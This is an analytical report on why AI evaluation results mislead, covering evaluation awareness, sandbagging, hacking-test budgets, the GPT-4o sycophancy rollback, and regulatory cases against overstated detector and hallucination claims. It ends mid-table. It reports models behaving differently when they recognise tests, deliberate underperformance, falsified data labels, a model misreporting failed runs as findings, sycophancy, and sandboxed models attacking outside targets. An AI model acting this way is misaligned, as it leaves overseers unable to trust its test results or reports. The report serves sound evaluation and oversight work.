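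Irregular has proposed a measure, cost per success, that makes the realistic standard more exact. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose the imaginary model Arden solves a hacking task 5% of the time in runs that cost 40 cents, and 30% of the time in runs that cost $10. Its cost per success is $8 in the short runs and about $33 in the long ones. Almost any criminal could afford the attack at either cost, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring and a 30% rate looks alarming. If Arden never solved a harder task in short runs, only long runs would show that it can solve the task and at what cost.

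The two standards differ less than they seem to when a model can break into a hardened network for $168, because a realistic attacker could pay for more computing than many tests have allowed. They still differ widely on specialized scaffolds and extra training, which take skill as well as money. A developer can report the score at several computing budgets instead of choosing one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the model's limit and can't claim that the limit is below a threshold.

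## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra: models that recognize tests or can underperform on them

Poor elicitation is the tester's fault, and better tools or a larger budget can often fix it. A model that can tell it is being tested can also distort the result itself. For this reason, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and sabotage, declined in February 2026 to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and warned that the model's good results were not substantial evidence.

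Evaluation awareness mainly distorts the results of behavioral tests. Suppose a model called Arden deceives users in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the test conversations, testers will measure a deception rate of 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, makes a model look less capable than it is. If a model can answer 60% of a set of virology questions but deliberately gets half of those wrong, it scores 30%, and its developer may conclude that the model doesn't need stronger safeguards. A model can recognize a test and still do its best, so evidence that it recognizes tests isn't evidence of sandbagging.

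Refusals also lower scores, but testers can see and correct for them, which they can't do for deliberate wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, above OpenAI's cut-off of 80%.

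### Apollo's inconclusive test of Opus 4.6

Apollo tested the alignment of Opus 4.6, meaning how well the model's aims and behavior match what its developer intends. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. The summary states that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

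Anthropic was already correcting the published card on 6 February, so Apollo had at most ten business days between first access and publication, compared with the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic reported on page 119 that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results". The introduction to the alignment assessment names two outside testers, the UK's AISI and Andon Labs, but not Apollo, and the key findings don't mention Apollo either. Someone who read only those pages would learn that Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 about as well aligned as any frontier model in most respects, but not that an outside tester had found its own results uninformative. Leaving Apollo out is defensible, since it provided no evidence. However, its reason for providing none also applies to Anthropic's own tests, many of which put the model in simulated situations.

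In the key findings, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness had a moderate effect on the model's behavior but did not think it was hiding important problems. The company cited its improved tests, its examination of the model's internal workings, and the model's behavior in pilot use. It then relied on this alignment assessment in a separate report on the risk of sabotage. According to METR (2026), which reviewed that report, Anthropic claimed that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

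Apollo had a milder version of this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, according to the model's card, quoted by Willison. Haiku 4.5 had often recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations.

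### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Apollo used what the model wrote to judge whether it was aware of being tested. AISI, which tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, also asked the model whether conversations were tests. The results, which Anthropic included in its system card, show that a model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognizing them.

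| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being in a test, unasked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". The model looks much less aware than its predecessors if evaluators count only the times it mentions being tested without being asked.

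The figures for single conversations are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model mistook a real conversation for a test. A model that called everything a test would score 100%. The paired comparison avoids this problem because the model must pick which of two conversations is the test, and guessing would be right half the time. In either format, a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

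Apollo and AISI both tested early versions of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned testing often in Apollo's tests and rarely in AISI's. They used different scenarios, and some look much more artificial than others. A developer that reports a low rate of test awareness on one set of tests therefore has not shown that the rate is low on another.

### Suppressing the signs of awareness

Anthropic has tried to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing that awareness inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes one such experiment. The model's internal signals for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they became active when it read emails that researchers had written to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model mentioned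 testing significantly less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

Anthropic's researchers recorded Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern associated with being in a test, then weakened that pattern while the model went through behavioral tests. As a control, they repeated this with patterns from pairs of prompts unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Without the control, they couldn't have told whether a change in behavior came from lower awareness of being tested or from interfering with the model at all.

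Researchers tried weakening four patterns in the model related to awareness of being tested. One, found by contrasting a test with an ordinary conversation, had a clear effect. Weakening it made the model mention testing less and moderately increased misaligned behavior, mostly helping people with harmful requests and obeying harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy the model. The overall rate of misaligned behavior rose above the ordinary rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero.

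This is better evidence than a count of how often the model mentions testing, because it measures a change in behavior. The result suggests that the ordinary tests made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic estimated that an Opus 4.6 much less aware of being tested would behave only slightly worse than the tests showed, and still substantially better than the older Opus 4.1.

That estimate could be too optimistic, because the suppression was incomplete. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words and found that unspoken awareness of being tested fell substantially but remained fairly common. The model therefore often still recognized the test when it produced the near-zero blackmail rate.

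The experiment could also exaggerate the problem. A request for help with a crime looks suspicious whether a tester or a criminal wrote it, and Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, suppressing the model's suspicion of a test might also remove caution that it would show in real use.

In its card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

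### What awareness did to GPT-6 Astra's results

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. At one high reasoning setting, the model showed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because there were so many runs, Astra's 95% confidence interval is narrow, about 0.10% to 0.27%. But Apollo believes low rates like this are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model was often aware it was being tested and Apollo had little time.

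Even if Astra mentioned the test in half of those 10,000 runs and all 17 falsifications happened in the other half, the rate in that half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. The runs in which Astra mentioned the test therefore can't explain the low rate on their own. The explanation remains uncertain because Astra may have recognized the test in other runs without writing anything about it.

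OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like contaminated ones. The comparison is apt because a good result no longer shows that a model can solve a problem if it has already seen the answers, or that it behaves well elsewhere if it recognizes the test. Either may still be true, but the test isn't enough to establish it.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and Sol each continue them in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than Sol's 2.8%. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness.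 This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work. OpenAI cautions that work inside the company differs from outside use.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and some of the flaws it noticed in the simulation were real. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in real use. AISI is still investigating this. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers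 had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before breaking the rules.

### Zero cases in 1,000 transcripts

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by Opus 4.6 in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpful answers, or signs that Opus 4.6 had considered any of these. A researcher reviewed each response in which Sonnet 4.5 raised a concern and found "no instances of explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6".

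The true rate could be above zero even though the grader found no cases in 1,000. If the grader never misses a case, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.3%, because a true rate of 0.3% would produce this result 5% of the time. In general, the limit is 0.3% divided by the share of cases the grader catches, so it doubles to 0.6% if the grader catches only half.

The limit is also higher for any single version of the model. Anthropic's sample mixed transcripts from four versions: two partly trained checkpoints, the final version, and a helpful-only version. The card doesn't give each version's share, but if the shares were equal, only 250 transcripts came from the final version.

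| Share of cases the grader catches | Highest plausible rate, 1,000 transcripts | Highest plausible rate, 250 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

A low average rate could also hide a high rate on a few important tests. If a model sandbagged to avoid stronger safeguards, doing so would help most on the tests that trigger them. If Anthropic's sample had covered 200 tasks evenly, each would have had five transcripts. Even with a perfect grader, finding no sandbagging in those five would be compatible with a rate of up to 45% on that task.

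Anthropic's account of the check doesn't include the share of sandbagging cases that Sonnet 4.5 catches. Evaluators could estimate this by telling a model to sandbag, mixing those transcripts with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the sandbagged ones Sonnet 4.5 flags. If it flagged 20 out of 20, its true catch rate would probably be at least 86%, and the limit for 1,000 transcripts would rise only slightly, to 0.35%. These figures would apply only to sandbagging that resembles the planted cases.

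Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness on page 148, where it writes that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected by an assessment like this". The summary on page 93 omits this caveat. There, Anthropic reports that it saw no sandbagging that would affect its decisions about safeguards, and briefly mentions some unexplained drops in scores.

Anthropic thinks that current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down their intention. Another test in the card gives a rough idea of how much this would help detection. Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without attracting suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 sandbagged in 20 of the 1,000 transcripts and revealed its intention in 26% of such cases, the chance that it would never reveal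 it would be about 0.2%. Anthropic's argument therefore works well for a model that reveals its intention even occasionally, but not for one that never does, and the drop from 74% to 26% suggests that newer models may do so less often.

The unexplained drops came from a second check, in which Anthropic compared training checkpoints on about 200 tasks. If a model started to sandbag partway through training, its scores might fall from one checkpoint to the next. Anthropic found notable drops on eight tasks and could explain six, three of them by refusals that disappeared in the helpful-only version. The other two tasks were tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not clearly understand why scores on them had fallen, but after a cursory investigation it attributed the drops to harmless variation. That may be right, since some scores will fall by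 chance when a developer compares so many. But sandbagging would matter most on tests like these, so the drops deserved a closer look. The check would also miss a model that had sandbagged at every checkpoint.

Anthropic also suppressed the patterns associated with awareness and refusal while Opus 4.6 answered questions about practical biology. Its scores did not change significantly, which is some evidence against sandbagging, but these were not the tests Anthropic uses to decide on safeguards.

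### Sandbagging on instruction and sandbagging unprompted

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer introduces from sandbagging that emerges from a model's own learned objectives or behavior. There is strong evidence that models can sandbag when people instruct or train them to. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly, and they can prove that the model still has the ability by removing the instruction or supplying a password that unlocks it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when prompted to, and that if the model tried to do so covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

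Such experiments don't show that a model would sandbag unasked, but they still matter to regulators because a dishonest developer could train its model to fail an official test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mention this possibility in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and add that a developer could also cause hidden underperformance by mistake. For example, training a model not to refuse might eliminate open refusals but leave a tendency to give deliberately poor answers.

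The evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is much weaker. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which some models schemed without being told to, including by strategically underperforming. But the researchers designed those experiments to see whether models would scheme, so the results don't show how often models do so in ordinary tests.

Some people who work with these models suspect that they underperform on purpose. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it dislikes. Williams has better access than outsiders, but this is a worry, not a finding. AISI tested Astra without prompting it to sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it doing so. AISI cautions that a model may act differently outside a simulation, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

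### Detecting sandbagging and removing it

A model that knows nothing about a subject should get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. A score far below that would suggest that it knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same principle to catch people who fake memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favor answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A score that isn't far below 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model tried its best.

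Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a more demanding experiment. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to sandbag. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and declared one of the sandbagging models the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

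The team did not have time to try training on every model and test, but later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have exposed the remaining sandbagging model and cleared one of the honest ones. Five models and one team of investigators are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The models may also have been unusually hard to catch, since a model that plans to sandbag in its written reasoning might give itself away. Even so, the investigators failed despite having far more access and time than an official who receives a model report.

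Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding something. This is less of a problem for safety decisions, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before they rely on a capability test.

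*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) found that adding random noise inside a model can also reveal hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their experiment ended. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues tested whether training still works when the people or models supervising it are less capable than the model being trained. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that the researchers trained a model to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time. The best combination of training methods then recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance in mathematics, science and programming.

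Those results held only while the model couldn't tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it clues to the difference, the share of its ability they recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer correctly during training, then resume sandbagging afterwards.

Both studies used models that researchers had trained to sandbag, mostly on short tasks with clear answers. Sandbagging that a model developed on its own might be harder to remove. A developer that uses training to rule out sandbagging should therefore report how much the training raised the score and whether the model could tell the training apart from the test that followed.

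## GPT-4o and the Workado detector: good test results that did not hold in use

A test can mislead even when the model performs as well as it can and nobody cheats, because people may use the model in ways the test did not measure. This problem, called test-deployment mismatch, can occur even if the developer tests the exact version it releases, which Meta did not do with Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI had good test results for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. Workado, a small company, advertised a score for its detector that was roughly right for research papers but badly wrong for its customers' marketing copy.

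### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

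The problem began in training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

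Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some thought this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly told these testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

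The A/B tests are the most instructive part of this case because they used the right model, real users and real requests, but had no measure that could tell a helpful answer from a flattering one. Thumbs-up ratings were also used in training, and a test that relies on the same measure as training can't show that the measure is bad. Votes on LMArena have this weakness too. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls quitting their job a brilliant idea, then regret quitting a month later.

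OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy that could have blocked the update. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. When the update was ready, its test results were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

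OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The promise about testers' judgment is the most important, because a sycophancy test would catch only sycophancy.

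An official who relied on system cards would have found nothing about this update, because OpenAI publishes them for big launches. This was one of several updates to an existing model, and OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. An official could still have asked OpenAI which kinds of bad behavior could stop an update and how it tested for each. In April 2025, an honest answer would not have included sycophancy.

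OpenAI has since measured sycophancy both before release and in use. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that the main version scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, which is 64% below the latest GPT-4o's score of 0.145. In a preliminary measurement on real ChatGPT traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the comparison is a good example for other developers because it shows that the offline test predicted the change in use fairly well.

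Concern about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI undid the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, which describes areas that may need more oversight, came after a New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling". Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to suicides. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Workado: different inputs

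The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, dealt with a simpler case of test results that did not hold in use. Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text, and advertised it to marketers, students and other writers as 98% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the model inside its detector. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it could recognize text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The students' training data contained no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from those three models.

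*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje's description of their own student project, lists an accuracy of 98.2% for the detector on abstracts. The students also tested the model on non-academic text and published those results, which the FTC cites.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| All texts classified correctly | 98.2% | 74.5% (best result) |
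| AI-written texts recognized as AI-written | 99.7% | 53.2% |

The students had trained similar detectors on introductions to Wikipedia articles, and the equivalent one classified 99.8% of those introductions correctly. A detector like this can therefore score almost perfectly on the kind of text it was trained on, but that score is little evidence of how well it classifies other text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain text.

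The FTC made its own figure for the detector look worse than it was. The figure, 53.2%, is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. The FTC's announcement of the case presented it as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, "just 53 percent", and an FTC director said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also label half of all human-written texts as AI-written, and the detector probably did much better than that. If both results for non-academic text come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, so its overall accuracy depends on the proportion of human and AI texts it is given.

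| Share of texts that are AI-written | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

On these assumptions, no mix of non-academic text gets the detector to 98%, so the case against Workado stands. The 53% is the right figure for a marketer who wants to know if a detector will notice AI-written copy, a use that the complaint mentions. But a teacher who worries about accusing honest students needs to know the share of human texts that the detector would wrongly flag, which is about 4%. Any accuracy figure for a detector should therefore come with the detector's two error rates and the mix of texts in the test.

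The FTC's complaint relies on results the students had posted online, so the case required no new test of the detector. The main question was whether Workado, when it made its claim, had evidence that the claim held for the text its customers would submit. Workado had only the result for academic text and had not tested the detector under the conditions in which customers would use it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since August 2025, forbids Workado from advertising how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep the records behind that evidence, including the test data and their source, the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics, any steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the statistical analysis with its intermediate results. It must keep any document that explains why the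 test data suit the product's expected uses. An official could request almost the same records from the developer of a general-purpose model, since they cover both overlap between training and test data and mismatch between the test and actual use.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must report to the FTC on its compliance. The order imposed no fine, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

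Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already requires sufficient evidence for any claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said Workado would have to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order has no such provision. Customers may therefore never see the evidence that the FTC can demand from Workado.

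### Pieces Technologies: a rate that outsiders couldn't check

In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, challenged an error rate that was much harder to check. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI model. At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's products. Healthcare Dive reports that Paxton considered the company's error rates "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by them.

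Pieces told the publication that it picks summaries at random and has a second AI compare them with the medical records and flag any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician reviews only the flagged summaries. The measured rate therefore depends on how many errors the second AI misses, just as Anthropic's search for sandbagging depended on its grader. Even if the AI never missed one, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. If the AI caught only half of severe hallucinations, Pieces would have to check about 600,000.

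The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard for this. The same is true of many new tests, and it is a good reason to publish the definition. A company that counts only errors likely to change a patient's treatment will report a lower rate than one that counts every wrong date, even if their software is equally good.

Pieces says Texas asked it for an interview and extensive documents on how it classified hallucinations, the rates it had reported, its supporting evidence and its calculations. The attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. The settlement didn't establish the true hallucination rate, so the case doesn't prove that the software did worse in hospitals than in the company's own checks.

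Under the settlement, Pieces paid no penalty. If it uses such rates in marketing, it must disclose what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, and submit to compliance monitoring. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one.

The FTC could prove its point more easily than Texas could, because someone else had already tested Workado's model on the right kind of text and published the result. In the Texas case, only Pieces had the data. Officials who oversee large AI developers are usually in the same position as Texas, so the power to demand documents is more valuable to them than skill in reading published ones.

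### Chatbots and the public: different users

A test with the right questions can still mislead if the user in the test is unlike the people who will use the product. Most medical tests of chatbots have no user, and the model instead receives a complete description of the case and gives an answer.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

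| | Chatbots alone (average) | People using the same chatbots | 
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. The models had enough knowledge to help, but participants often left out important details. When a chatbot did name a relevant condition, participants didn't always include it in their answer.

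Losses at each step can combine to produce a drop this large. Suppose the imaginary model Arden identifies 95% of conditions when it has all the details. If users give it enough details 60% of the time, and accept a correct suggestion 60% of the time, only about 34% (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6) will end up with the right answer. Raising Arden's score from 95% to 100% would add less than two percentage points. Teaching it to ask better questions could add far more, but a test without users wouldn't measure that improvement.

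Bean and colleagues also had another AI model play the patient, as a cheaper substitute for human participants. These simulated conversations did not predict the failures that occurred with people. The chatbots in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at questioning users, but a developer can't show that with a higher score on a medical exam.

In tests of dangerous abilities, this mismatch can exaggerate the risk. The 2025 laboratory trial suggested that a novice attacker may get much less help from a model than its score implies.

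### Epoch AI's own work: different tasks

A high benchmark score can also fail to carry over to a job that involves different work. Benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade, and much office work can't be graded that way. Epoch AI tested the difference on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October. Epoch AI graded each model's output against a list of what it would expect from an employee. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these expectations on average. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

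Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out a small pilot experiment on other AI models. One of Astra's mistakes would be familiar to anyone who runs evaluations. It set the models' token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The output might have met many items on Epoch AI's list and still have misled a reader.

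*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November and that none met its standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. The index would therefore have been almost no help to someone choosing between them for work like Epoch AI's.

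A combined index can hide such differences because strengths in one area cancel out weaknesses in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, while Astra set a record in mathematics.

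The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks. The October round used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round also used 11, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The result is also specific to Epoch AI's work and standards, and a law firm or hospital might rank the models differently. It is good evidence that models tied on an index can perform differently at work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

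Epoch AI could act on the test's results, which was an advantage over most benchmarks. It dropped a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates basic charting in its daily work.

### Monitoring after release

Developers can fairly reply that no test before release covers everything people will do with a model. One lesson OpenAI drew from the GPT-4o update was that "our evals won't catch everything". Hundreds of millions of people make requests that no tester would think of, and their habits change. OpenAI saw many more people seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT than it had a year earlier, but it hadn't focused on that use.

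But this reply is a weaker excuse than it seems. OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy, since its own rules discouraged it and its testers had sensed that something was off. Workado didn't need to write a test, because the students had already published their results. The failure in the Oxford trial was harder to foresee, since simulated patients did not reveal it, though a modest trial with real people did. A developer that appeals to the limits of testing should therefore explain why it could not have tested for the particular problem.

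The best argument for monitoring is that some failures are too rare for any test of practical size to catch reliably. Suppose Arden gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a case. But if people have 10 million conversations with Arden each day, it will give such advice about 100 times a day. Monitoring also uses the actual requests, users and work, so it avoids all three kinds of mismatch.

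Real-world use doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize the problem. If OpenAI had relied only on thumbs-up ratings after releasing the GPT-4o update, it might have concluded that all was well, as it did after the A/B tests. A developer sees the conversation but usually not what happens next, such as whether a patient went to hospital or a manager used a flawed report. If people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer may see nothing.

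Monitoring also finds harm only after it has begun. That was tolerable for OpenAI because it could restore the old version within days, though some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. Depending on monitoring would be a poor plan for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, where the first clear sign of harm might be an attack. OpenAI likewise relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knows about, and expects real-world use to help it find subtler problems, such as changes in tone.

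Releasing an update more slowly can reduce the harm it does before monitoring finds a fault. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to all users in about a day and then spent two days watching the results. If it had released the update to only 1% of users for those two days, about 5 million people a week would have been exposed instead of 500 million, which is still enough to reveal a common fault. A rare fault takes proportionally longer to show up the same number of times in a smaller group, so a developer has to decide how long to wait at each stage.

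Officials have difficulty checking how a model performs in use because the developer holds the data. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a shift in tone across millions of conversations may never count as an incident. Officials can ask what the developer measures in use, what result would make it withdraw an update, and how long the withdrawal would take. They can also ask for the measurements from use that correspond to the main tests in the model report. If these disagree with the test results, the measurements from use are usually the better guide, provided they cover more than whether people liked the answers.

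## Which questions would have caught these errors, and what reading cannot settle

Most of the eight errors are easy to explain in hindsight. The table lists what each headline claim left out, a question that would have exposed the gap, and where an official could have found the answer.

| Case | Headline claim | Direction of error | Missing fact | Question that exposes it | Where the answer was |
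|---|---|---|---|---|---|
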